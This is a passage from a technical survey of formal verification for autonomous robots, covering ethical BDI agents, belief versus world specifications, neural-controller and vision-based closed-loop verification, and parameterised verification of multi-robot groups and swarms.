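| turn left | damage to itself (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| turn right | damage to itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
| continue | collision with a crewed aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, and would do so however many lesser principles that plan violated, because no number of minor violations adds up to a more serious one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking also ignores degree, since a principle is either violated or not. A remote chance of hitting a person counts as much as a near certainty if the planner gives both the same label. Fisher and colleagues list probability first among their topics for future work.

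In a second scenario, another aircraft is approaching head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk, may also hit something on the ground, and breaks the rule against low flying. AJPF checked four formulas, one for each principle, allowing each plan to either succeed or fail. Together, the formulas establish that if the agent's chosen plan violates a principle, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

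Those four formulas do not quite prove that the agent picks the most ethical plan. An agent that attempted the emergency landing before returning to base would also have satisfied them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the formulas do not account for the landing's additional violations. Dennis and colleagues mention that further formulas of the same kind could establish the full result.

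Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* lists three checks for the 2016 work. In the one that directly tests the agent's choices, the researchers gave the agent unnamed plans with every combination of violated principles and confirmed that it always selected the least unethical plan. In another, they fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, and the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no empty field. In the third, they varied whether the plans succeeded. The resulting guarantee, in the words of the 2016 abstract, is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

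Such a proof covers only the agent's choices given its beliefs, which may be false. In the 2013 prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. If a real planner reported a crowded field as empty, the aircraft would land among people and the theorem would still be true. The proof about the consequence engine that steers a robot towards people in danger has the same limit. A proof of this kind also doesn't show that the ranking is good. Dennis and Fisher investigate that separately by checking whether the agent does the right thing in particular scenarios.

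### The agent inside the agent

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) criticises this approach with a thought experiment. A machine contains a smaller decision-maker, an "agentic homunculus", that can output only G, for "choose a good action", or B, for "choose a bad action". The developer makes the homunculus always output G, which is easy to prove. The machine then has provably good intentions, but whether it acts well depends on what the rest of it does when it receives a G.

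Jilk accepts that the agents of Fisher and colleagues are less empty than this, since their beliefs and goals are about aircraft and runways and their outputs affect what happens. But Jilk objects that the proof is manageable only because it omits the hard part, which is how the machine interprets what it senses and carries out what it decides. To follow the rule "never kill a human", for example, even a machine that recognises humans perfectly needs a model of what killing is. A list of weapons and poisons will never be complete, and replacing "kill" with "cause a death" only raises the same difficulty about "cause".

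Jilk describes correctly what the proofs cover, but Fisher and colleagues had already said the same. They state that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its overall effects, and they divide verification into two tasks. The first is to show that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. The second is to find out how accurate and reliable those beliefs are, which they leave to other techniques. On this reply, Jilk is faulting work on the first task for not accomplishing the second. Jilk also grants that the approach can be useful in a narrow and regulated domain, and aviation is a good example of one. Jilk's paper mainly argues against the hope of certainty about *general* artificial intelligence, which would have to work in any environment.

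The reply is correct but incomplete, because someone must also show that the body carries out the decision. In the architecture of Fisher and colleagues, this third task falls to those who analyse the control layer and test the hardware. The comparison with people also implies a stricter standard than it first seems to. We blame a driver who hits a child after failing to look, even though we would excuse one who could not have seen the child. Fisher and colleagues include this duty to look in their account of human safety, which requires the person to consider all the available information, but their formula about bad consequences omits it. A robot that never consulted its rear camera would satisfy the formula while reversing over someone. To hold the robot to the human standard, an engineer would have to add formulas specifying when it must look.

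A recent robot shows how much can separate a belief from a fact. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a Gwendolen agent in charge of safety on a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified software steers the robot. The agent watches the laser scanner and has a single plan: on perceiving that an obstacle is too close, meaning within five centimetres, send the stop command and record the belief "stopped". The requirement was that the robot must stop immediately. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the researchers verified a weaker property:

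□ (B too_close ⇒ ◇ B stopped)

As in the plan about eating, the agent adds the second belief itself, so it would believe that it had stopped even if the stop command never reached the wheels. Verifying the formula is useful because it shows that the plan runs to its end, but it shows almost nothing about the robot's motion.

Benjumea and colleagues also modelled the component that sits between the steering software and the wheels, and proved that it replaces every movement command with zero speed once the agent has requested a stop. They then tested the robot in a laboratory, moving cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. This roughly follows the division of labour that Fisher and colleagues had recommended, and the evidence about execution answers part of Jilk's objection. Perception remains a weak point because the agent and the steering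 software in this prototype share one laser scanner, so neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses.

### Robots with no readable beliefs

Everything so far depends on a belief store that the checker can read, which many newer robots lack. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements directly. Its program contains no explicit belief such as "an obstacle is near", so B has nothing to refer to. The checker also cannot feasibly branch on every possible input when the input is an image rather than a handful of yes-or-no facts.

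One response is to look for beliefs inside the network. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tried this with OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate. They recorded the activity in each of the network's 33 hidden layers at each time step, then trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict facts from this activity. Some facts concerned objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and others were closer to intentions, such as whether the arm should now move towards the plate. The probes' accuracy exceeded 0.90 in most layers. The researchers also fed the predictions into the belief store of a conventional reasoning system as the robot worked.

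That is a promising start on making such a model interpretable, but it does not restore the method. Lu and colleagues trained the probes to predict the true state of the simulated world, using only episodes in which the robot succeeded. To verify an agent's choices, we need to know what the agent believes, especially when it is wrong. The accuracy figure should also be read with caution, because the researchers kept facts that were true in as few as 1% of frames and did not balance the data. For a fact that is true 5% of the time, a probe that always answered "false" would be right 95% of the time.

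A deeper difference is that a Gwendolen agent selects its plans by consulting its belief store, so its beliefs are its reasons for acting, whereas a probe only reads information from the network from outside. The network may contain the information that the bowl is on the plate but move the arm for some other reason. A proof about the probe's output would then not be about what caused the movement.

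Another route is to verify the network itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part, describes progress in analysing neural networks in isolation. It treats turning those results into guarantees about a whole system as an open problem, partly because learned components lack an explicit, interpretable meaning.

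They also describe a more modest arrangement, in which a belief-desire-intention agent supervises a learned controller and intercepts its unsafe actions. *Safe-ROS* has this structure, although its agent supervises a conventional navigation package. The proof covers only the supervisor, so the learned controller can remain opaque. However, the supervisor protects only against hazards covered by its few beliefs. An agent whose beliefs cover only obstacles within five centimetres will not prevent a learned controller from filming in an occupied bathroom. The supervisor's intervention may also be the wrong one. Benjumea and colleagues warn that a robot that stops beside a hazard is not necessarily safe.

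## Verifying the agent together with a model of its environment

Whether a robot is safe when it stops beside a hazard depends on what the world does next, and a formula about the robot's beliefs cannot settle that. Many researchers therefore write the specification about the state of the world. They then prove it of the closed loop formed by the agent and a model of its surroundings. Take the constraint that the hospital's delivery robot must not drive into people. An engineer can write it in either style:

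□ (B person_ahead ⇒ I stop)

□ (moving ⇒ d > 0)

The belief formula requires the robot to intend to stop whenever it believes that a person is ahead. In the world formula, d is the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, so the robot must never touch anyone while it is moving. The two formulas often disagree:

| What happens | Belief formula | World formula |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a person and the robot drives into them | holds | fails |
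| The robot detects a person, tries to stop and skids into them | holds | fails |
| The robot detects a person and drives on, and the person jumps clear | fails | holds |

The robot in the last row was merely lucky, and a robot with this habit would fail verification against the world formula. A proof has to cover every run that the model allows, including those in which the person does not jump.

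A checker can verify the belief formula from the agent's policy αᵢ alone, but for the world formula it also needs the starting states, the observation function and the world's response, τ. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues avoided τ because a detailed model can hide assumptions. But the world formula is the one that matters to the people in the corridor, and anyone who wants to prove it has to accept that risk.

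### What may happen, and how likely it is

In a *non-deterministic* environment model, τ lists what may happen next but not how likely each outcome is, as in the four-state doorway example. In a *probabilistic* model, each outcome has a probability. Verifying the same doorway gives different results under the two models.

Suppose somebody steps in front of the robot in one crossing out of 1,000. The non-deterministic model records only that this may happen, so □ ¬contact fails, just as the property would if it happened once in a billion crossings. The probabilistic model gives each crossing a 99.9% chance of being safe. The chance that 1,000 crossings are all safe is 37%, and for an unlimited number it is zero. Probabilistic specifications therefore usually cover a fixed period or number of tasks.

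Liveness properties are easier to satisfy in the probabilistic model. In the non-deterministic model, even with the gate fitted, ◇ delivered held only under the assumption that the doorway keeps becoming free. Now suppose that a person in the doorway leaves with a probability of 10% at each step. The chance that they are still there after 50 steps is about 0.5%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, so the robot delivers the medicine with probability 1. This result still depends on an assumption about the doorway, the 10% figure, which would be wrong for a patient who had fainted there.

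A proof over a non-deterministic model shows that the property holds on every path in the model. The result carries over to the real hospital, whatever the probabilities are, if the real next state is always among those listed in the model. It doesn't cover events outside that list, and when the proof fails, the counterexample may be extremely unlikely. A proof over a probabilistic model gives a probability, such as the 0.71875 chance that the second human falls in the grid world. Individual runs may still go wrong, and the accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities used in the model.

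Modellers can also combine free choice with chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a model checker for games in which several players choose freely and everything else is left to chance. A designer can make the robot one player and the person another, then calculate the probability of a safe crossing that the robot can guarantee however the person moves. This suits people fairly well, since nobody can reliably assign probabilities to their decisions. It is also pessimistic, because it treats the person as an opponent, so the designer can instead give each player its own goal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that free choice and chance can interact in subtle ways and produce unexpected results.

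### Neural agents and the time limit

Hosseini and colleagues use non-deterministic models and verify policies that are neural networks with memory. These *recurrent* networks pass some of their numbers from each step to the next. Most of their units apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The method requires everything in the model to be piecewise linear, or made up of finitely many straight pieces. ReLU is piecewise linear, but the equations for a swinging pole are not, because they contain sines and cosines. The researchers replace such curves with straight segments, so a result holds for the original equations only as far as the segments match them.

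What can be proved then depends on whether the specification has a time limit. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification over a fixed number of steps is decidable. Any such specification reduces to a finite combination of statements of the form "after i steps, this inequality holds". The states the system can reach after i steps are the solutions of a finite list of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables. The length of this list grows only in proportion to i. To check an inequality, an algorithm can find the largest value that the quantity takes among those solutions and compare it with the bound in the inequality.

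Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable in general. A recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program. Hosseini and colleagues place such a network in the simplest possible environment, which returns each output as the next input. Deciding whether the output eventually exceeds a threshold is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do. The proof relies on unlimited numerical precision. A real controller has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, though usually far too many to search. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but not methods that work for many.

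### Following a robot for three steps

*Bound propagation* needs the least computation of the methods that cover a fixed number of steps. It replaces each quantity with an interval that is certain to contain it, then passes the intervals through the sensor, the controller and the physics, one step at a time.

Consider a robot that drives along a corridor. Let x be its distance to the right of the centre line in centimetres. The robot starts with x between −2 and 2 and must keep x between −6 and 6. Its sensor reads o = x + e, where the error e is at most 1 centimetre either way and may change at every step. The controller corrects half of the measured offset by moving the robot sideways by a = −o/2, so the new position is x + a.

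At the start, x lies between −2 and 2, so o lies between −3 and 3 and a lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Adding the intervals for x and a puts the new position between −3.5 and 3.5. Repeating the calculation gives the middle column below:

| Step | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | −3.5 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −5.75 to 5.75 | −1.25 to 1.25 |
| 3 | −9.125 to 9.125 | −1.125 to 1.125 |

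The robot is safe and drifts towards the centre, but the method can no longer prove this by the third step, when the interval extends beyond the limit of 6 centimetres. The bound of 3.5 comes from combining a position 2 centimetres to the right with a command to move another 1.5 centimetres to the right. This combination cannot occur, because the controller gives that command only when the robot is on the left. The intervals record the possible positions and the possible commands, but not which command goes with which position. This *over-approximation* never misses a real danger, but it can add imaginary ones, and the additions compound from step to step.

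One remedy is to work with the formulas for longer before inserting numbers. Substituting the controller's formula into the one for the new position gives x − (x + e)/2 = (x − e)/2, which yields the true ranges in the right-hand column.

The other remedy is to split the starting interval. The verifier can cut it into four pieces, each 1 centimetre wide, and analyse each separately. The piece from 1 to 2 leads to positions between −0.5 and 2, and the piece from 0 to 1 leads to positions between −1 and 1.5. The two pieces below 0 give the mirror images of these ranges. All four ranges lie between −2 and 2, so the crude method now succeeds, but it takes four calculations instead of one. For a drone whose state consists of twelve numbers, splitting each number's interval into four would produce 4¹², or nearly 17 million, pieces.

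### An exact encoding

Substitution is harder when the controller is a neural network, because each ReLU unit follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The exact method gives every unit a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. For y = max(0, x), and a constant M larger than x can ever be in size, the constraints are:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ

If δ is 1, the constraints force y to equal x, and if δ is 0, they force y to be 0. The system then becomes a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Hosseini and colleagues build it step by step, so the program for step t contains the program for step t − 1, plus new variables for the new state and memory. The solver searches for a solution that breaks the specification. If none exists, the specification holds in the model. The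 encoding uses no over-approximation.

The number of switches is what makes this slow. The largest network that Hosseini and colleagues tested has 64 recurrent units, so a ten-step program has hundreds of switches, and in the worst case the solver's work doubles with each one. Bound propagation can help by fixing switches in advance, as an example from their paper shows. A small network receives two new inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps a memory z that starts at 0:

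z(t) = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + z(t−1))

The question is whether z can exceed 2 within three steps. Interval bounds show that z grows by at most 1 per step, which rules this out for the first two steps but not for the third. The bounds also show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, which fixes one of the switches and leaves two cases. If x₂ is at least x₁, the network adds −2x₁ to its memory, z. Otherwise it adds −(x₁ + x₂). Neither amount is ever positive, so z stays at 0 forever.

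### Guarantees without a time limit

Although no algorithm can settle every unlimited specification, finite arguments settle many of them:

| Specification | A proof needs | A refutation needs |
|---|---|---|
| □ p (always p) | an invariant in which p holds | a path that violates p within k steps |
| ◇ p (eventually p) | every path reaching p within k steps | a loop that never reaches p |

An *invariant* is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. For the corridor robot, the interval from −2 to 2 is an invariant, because one step from anywhere inside it ends inside it. Checking this one step by arithmetic proves that the robot stays within 2 centimetres of the centre line forever. For neural agents, the states in the set must include the network's memory as well as the world. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. They work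 forwards from the initial states, as in the doorway example. They also start from all conceivable states and apply the system's step repeatedly, until every state that is still reachable satisfies p.

A *loop*, or lasso, is a path that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, without reaching p. The environment can then repeat the same choices forever. Bound propagation cannot establish that such a loop exists, because the repeated state might be imaginary.

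The paper's pseudocode for this search is looser than its definition of a loop, because it reports a loop as soon as the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. For example, a robot that starts at metre 0 or metre 1 of a corridor and moves forward one metre per step can be at metre 1 both at the start and after one step. The pseudocode would report a loop, although the robot never revisits a position and always reaches metre 5. A sound search has to find the repetition on a single path, which the integer program makes possible because it has separate variables for every step.

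### What the tests settled

Hosseini and colleagues tried their method on four standard simulated tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check:

| Task | Recurrent units per agent | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 16 or 32 | always near upright | 2 to 12 seconds for two of three policies; two timeouts for the third |
| Pendulum: swing a pendulum up | 10 or 20 | eventually upright | 32 seconds to 2.4 hours; three timeouts |
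| Lunar Lander: land a craft in wind | 64 | tilt below a limit at a given step, up to step 10 | at most about 9 minutes |
| Simple Spread: two or four agents move to landmarks | 16 | one agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning, over at most 9 steps | time grows almost exponentially with the steps |

The Cart Pole result is the most impressive, because it includes a proof that one policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. That policy has two layers of 16 units. Verification timed out twice on a policy with the same total number of units in a single layer of 32, so the number of units does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The printed specification limits the pole's tilt in only one direction, presumably by mistake, since a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it.

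In the pendulum task, bound propagation alone settled none of the twelve checks. Any refutation in that task is sound only if the software looks for loops on a single path, as the definition requires. In the lunar task, bound propagation settled the first two steps in a tenth of a second or less, but nothing beyond the third. The measured gain over the best earlier method at step 10 is about fourfold, smaller than the order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier methods claimed in the abstract.

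These agents receive only a few numbers as input, and their environments are simple. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) covers systems with harder physics, though its controllers have no memory. Its verifier, CLIPPER, combines the two remedies from the corridor example. It carries formulas across several time steps and splits whatever is still too loosely bounded, including states in the middle of a run. On twelve problems from a 2025 verification competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed the reachable states for the four that do not. It solved every problem that any rival tool solved.

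The two failures were a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with only four, and the other tools failed on both as well. CLIPPER has trouble partly because it reports the possible states at each step as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When the true set of states turns, as it does when a vehicle changes its heading, the box must grow to contain it. A box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If each step starts from the previous box and turns it another 45 degrees, the error multiplies, and after a full circle the box is 16 times too wide. Manganaris and colleagues say this *wrapping effect* is a major reason early attempts to verify neural controllers in a closed loop gave such loose results.

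### Adding a camera

A camera makes the proof much harder because the observation function must then turn a state of the world into an image, and nobody can write such a function down. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the function with a small trained neural network. The network takes the car's speed, its distance to an obstacle, and settings for conditions such as the lighting, and renders the image a camera would take. Each setting has a range, and the proof covers every combination of settings at every step, including lighting that changes twenty times a second. The model is therefore non-deterministic.

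In their main test, a car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another turns the estimate and the speed into a braking command. The researchers divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one:

| | Greyscale images | Colour images |
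|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with an unsafe run | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells not settled | 0 | 1,825 |
| Hours on one graphics processor | 1,043 | 550 |

The greyscale test uses an image generator from an earlier benchmark, on which the best previous verifier had left 38% of the cells unsettled. Nobody had previously published results on this problem for colour images. Nearly all of the unsettled colour cells are ones the verifier had not yet reached, and the researchers estimate that the full job would take about 3,600 hours.

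The unsafe cells are weaker evidence about the networks than their number suggests, because in about 32% of the grid no controller could have avoided the obstacle. With the paper's constants, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop.

The perception network matters more for the future of the method. In ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a simple network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a network of 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the mechanism behind today's large models. However, the larger network's distance estimates are off by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 for the smaller one, so choosing the network that is easier to verify makes the car's distance measurements less accurate. All these proofs concern the artificial camera, and Akinwande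 and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real one.

### The models that drive robots now

A network of 1.73 million parameters is tiny by current standards. NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7 has 3 billion, more than 1,700 times as many, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model with 552 billion. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) uses GPT-6, a general-purpose model, to control robots directly. A network's architecture can also be an obstacle to verification. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for instance, assumes a network of fully connected ReLU layers. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verification tools make similar assumptions, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

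Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, accept that policies of this size are too large to verify, so they split the robot's controller in two and verify only the smaller part. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from those numbers and the readings of a simple sensor such as a laser scanner. The verifier looks for sensor readings at which the small network avoids unsafe actions for every possible list of numbers, so the proof holds even if the large model hallucinates.

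For a wheeled robot in a simulated room, this certified 79% of the possible inputs. For the rest, a filter replaces unsafe actions. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the filter, but collided in 28% of runs without it. Eighteen runs is a small sample, and a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would have no collisions in that many runs about one time in twenty. The certificate is also statistical, and allows up to 0.5% of the certified inputs to be unsafe.

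The verified property concerns single decisions. It has the form "if the scanner shows an obstacle this close, do not drive forward", and the proof uses no model of the environment. The result is therefore closer to the work of Fisher and colleagues, with sensor readings in place of beliefs, than to a proof that the robot never hits anyone.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys an arrangement that keeps the closed loop. A language model sets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller with a mathematical guarantee handles the motion. The analysis treats the language model's slowness as a delay and its mistakes as a disturbance of limited size. If the fast loop tolerates such disturbances, the whole system should stay within a margin that grows with the size of the mistakes. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than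 a theorem, and consider the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

In both designs, the proof treats the large model as part of the environment and assumes only that its behaviour stays within a stated range. Like a supervising belief-desire-intention agent, the small, verified part can enforce only constraints that it can check itself, such as keeping clear of walls. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot should not place a glass near the edge of a table. Applying this rule requires the large model's understanding of the scene, so the small part cannot enforce it.

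## Verifying the whole group of agents as one system

A proof about one agent usually treats its peers as part of the environment. Some constraints do not fit this pattern because they apply to several agents at once. For example, a hospital with five delivery robots may require that at least one is always free to answer an emergency call. No single robot can satisfy that rule for the group, so an engineer cannot check it by looking at one robot at a time.

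Other constraints work for one robot but fail when several robots follow them. Suppose the hospital buys a second delivery robot and programs both to let any other robot waiting at the doorway go first. Either robot on its own crosses as soon as the doorway is free. When the two arrive together from opposite sides, each waits for the other, and neither ever delivers its medicine. Both programs work as their designer intended, and the fault appears only in a model that contains both robots.

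Researchers who think such cases are typical build and verify a single model of the whole group. These models can include any interaction the modeller thinks of, but they grow very quickly.

### Ten states each

*Interpreted systems* are a standard way to model groups of agents. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol that lists the actions available to it in each local state, and a rule that updates its local state. A global state consists of one local state for each agent.

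The format also defines "knowledge" exactly. Robot i knows φ, written Kᵢ φ, if φ is true in every possible global state in which robot i has its current local state. Unlike a Gwendolen agent's beliefs, knowledge in this sense cannot be false, because the actual global state is always one of those states.

If each robot has ten local states, n robots have up to 10ⁿ joint states. This exponential growth is called *state explosion*. Six robots can have a million joint states, which is about as many as a checker can store one by one, and fifteen can have 10¹⁵. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) wrote that the more efficient checkers of the time could handle about 10¹⁵ states "and beyond".

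How far beyond depends on how regular the states are. One of these checkers, MCMAS, is an open-source tool for interpreted systems. It stores a set of states as a compressed diagram of yes-or-no decisions instead of a list. "All states in which robot 1 has halted" takes a single decision to describe, however many other robots there are. Kouvaros and Lomuscio ran MCMAS on groups of very simple robots:

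| Robots | Joint states | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 14 minutes |
| 90 | unknown | no result after an hour |

So 10¹⁵ was never a hard limit. The explosion still occurs, since doubling the number of robots made the check take 48 times as long. These robots also never get in each other's way, which helps the compression. The tools reach their limits with far fewer agents when the agents are more realistic. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) verified groups of at most four neural agents. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier series of studies in which the model of each robot stayed close to its real controller, and checks were feasible only for fewer than four robots.

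### A robot on a track, then any number of robots

The number of robots in a warehouse may change every week, and a proof for a group of 30 does not cover a group of 31. *Parameterised verification* aims to prove a property for every number of agents. No algorithm can do this for all kinds of agents. For some kinds there is a *cutoff*, a group size for which checking the property also settles whether it holds for every larger group.

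Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate this with a robot on a straight track whose places are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The robot starts at 0. At each step the environment may push it one place forward. The robot's only action is to halt, after which it stays put. Its sensor reports its place with an error of at most one. The robot must not halt at place 0 or 1, and once it enters the goal region (places 2 to 4), it must never leave. Its only rule is to halt when the sensor reads 3 or more.

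| Place | Possible readings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, 1 | carries on |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | carries on |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | halts if it reads 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | halts unless it reads 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | always halts |

The robot therefore always stays within the rules, although its sensor readings never establish its exact position. No other whole-number threshold works. With a threshold of 2 it might halt at place 1, and with a threshold of 4 it might read 3 at place 4 and roll on to place 5.

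Now take any number of these robots, each on its own track with its own faulty sensor. The environment pushes every robot that has not halted one place forward before it pushes any of them again. Kouvaros and Lomuscio check four specifications, each for all robots i and all other robots j:

| Specification | Meaning | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ (goalᵢ → □ goalᵢ) | a robot in the goal region stays there | 1 | holds |
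| □ (restrictedᵢ → ¬haltedᵢ) | no robot halts at place 0 or 1 | 1 | holds |
| □ (haltedᵢ → Kᵢ goalⱼ) | a halted robot knows that every other robot is in the goal region | 2 | holds |
| □ (haltedᵢ → Kᵢ haltedⱼ) | a halted robot knows that every other robot has halted | 2 | fails |

The third specification holds because the robots advance in step. When one halts, it has reached at least place 2, and so have the others. The fourth fails because two robots at place 2 may read 3 and 2, and then one halts while the other continues.

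The cutoff is the number of different robots the formula mentions. Two robots have 201 joint states, and checking those states is enough to determine whether the last two specifications hold, however many more robots are added.

The proof compares a large group with a group of two. In any run of the large group, robots 1 and 2 behave in a way that is also possible when they are alone, because the other robots' moves look like pauses when only these two are watched. Conversely, any run of two robots extends to a run of the large group if each extra robot copies robot 1. Robots 1 and 2 can therefore behave in the same ways in both groups, apart from pauses, so a formula about them holds in both groups or in neither.

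This argument needs strong restrictions:

- All agents are copies of one template.
- Each action involves either one agent alone or all of them together.
- An agent's next local state depends only on its present one and its own action, so it cannot respond in different ways to what the environment does.
- The specification is about all paths and does not use the operator "at the next step", because with that operator a formula can count the agents.

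Under these restrictions, a property of a single robot holds in a crowd exactly when it holds for the robot alone. The restrictions make verification easy, but they also exclude most of the reasons for verifying a group. For example, the robots on their separate tracks could not collide. The theorem does not cover the two polite robots, because each responds to where the other is. It also does not cover Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut, because each car's wait depended on the others' requests.

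### Attackers in numbers

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a problem in which the number of agents does matter. A robotic cannon defends a position against attacking robots. Each robot must go through waypoint A or waypoint B to reach the position. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other. Each blast destroys at least one robot at the waypoint, but not necessarily all.

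A single attacker cannot reach the target if the cannon blocks A and fires whenever something appears at B. Two attackers that move to B together may succeed, because the blast may destroy only one of them. An engineer who tested the defence against only one attacker at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that no attacker can ever reach the target.

Later methods by Kouvaros and Lomuscio cover some systems with this much interaction, but they give no answer if they cannot first establish that a cutoff exists. Felli and colleagues use a method that needs no cutoff. Their software starts from a description of the bad states, such as "some attacker is at the target", works out what must have been true one step earlier, and repeats this. The system is unsafe if the search reaches an initial state, and safe if it runs out of new descriptions without reaching one. Because the descriptions refer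 to "some attacker" rather than a fixed list of attackers, they cover groups of every size.

The approach also allows several kinds of agent, and agents whose data can take infinitely many values. But it handles only safety properties, and its search is certain to finish only if the conditions for actions and the description of the bad states have a restricted form.

### Moving on an old observation

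Timing can make a group impossible to verify even when the number of agents is fixed. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies identical robots on a ring of positions whose size may vary. The robots have no memory of past actions, send no messages and do not share a sense of direction. Each robot looks at where the others are, computes a move, and then moves one position or stays where it is. Verifying safety means checking whether the group can ever reach a bad arrangement, such as two robots in the same position, on a ring of any permitted size.

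If all the robots look and move at the same moment, an algorithm can always determine whether they could collide. The robots must cope with any collision-free starting arrangement, so if a run ends in a collision, the arrangement just before it was itself a permitted start. It is therefore enough to check whether any collision-free arrangement leads to a collision in a single step. Sangnier and colleagues write this question as a formula about whole numbers, with addition and comparison, that existing software can decide. The same argument works if only some of the robots act at each step, as long as those robots look and move together.

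It fails for asynchronous robots, because a robot may look, pause, and move only after the others have moved. Sangnier and colleagues prove that safety is then undecidable. Their proof uses 42 robots to simulate a program with two counters. The distances between certain robots store the counters' values, and the robots' movements carry out the program. One robot observes the starting arrangement but delays its move, and another moves only once the program has halted. The delayed move then causes a collision. An algorithm that could always predict collisions could therefore also tell whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

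Whether the robots can get to a desired arrangement from every start is undecidable under all three kinds of timing.

Real robots are asynchronous unless somebody synchronises them, so the negative result applies by default. Designers can make safety decidable again by using an algorithm that calls for at most one robot to move in any arrangement, because the three kinds of timing then allow the same arrangements. Software can check whether an algorithm has this property. However, the robots then have to take turns, which loses much of the benefit of having several robots that can work at the same time.

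Such checks are useful even for small groups. Sangnier and colleagues report that handwritten proofs about these robots are error-prone and that model checking has found mistakes in published algorithms.

### Swarms and physical motion

A swarm is a group of fairly simple robots that carry out a task together without central control. Each robot senses and communicates only over short distances, and the swarm's behaviour emerges from many local interactions. That behaviour is hard to predict even though each robot is easy to understand.

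Schupp and colleagues object that most attempts to verify swarms leave out physical motion. In such a model, a robot is in one cell of a grid, or in a state such as "searching", and jumps to the next without needing time to turn or distance to brake. The model can therefore miss some behaviour, as the grid version of Winfield's rescue robot did when it left out dithering. Schupp and colleagues argue that a swarm's collective behaviour may depend on such details, and that a robot, unlike a program, can damage things.

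They therefore use *hybrid automata*, which combine discrete modes with quantities that change continuously according to differential equations. In their case study, robots synchronise their lights. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and the clock returns to 0. A robot that sees a flash multiplies its own clock value by a fixed factor, say 1.3, or resets it to 0 if the result would be 1 or more.

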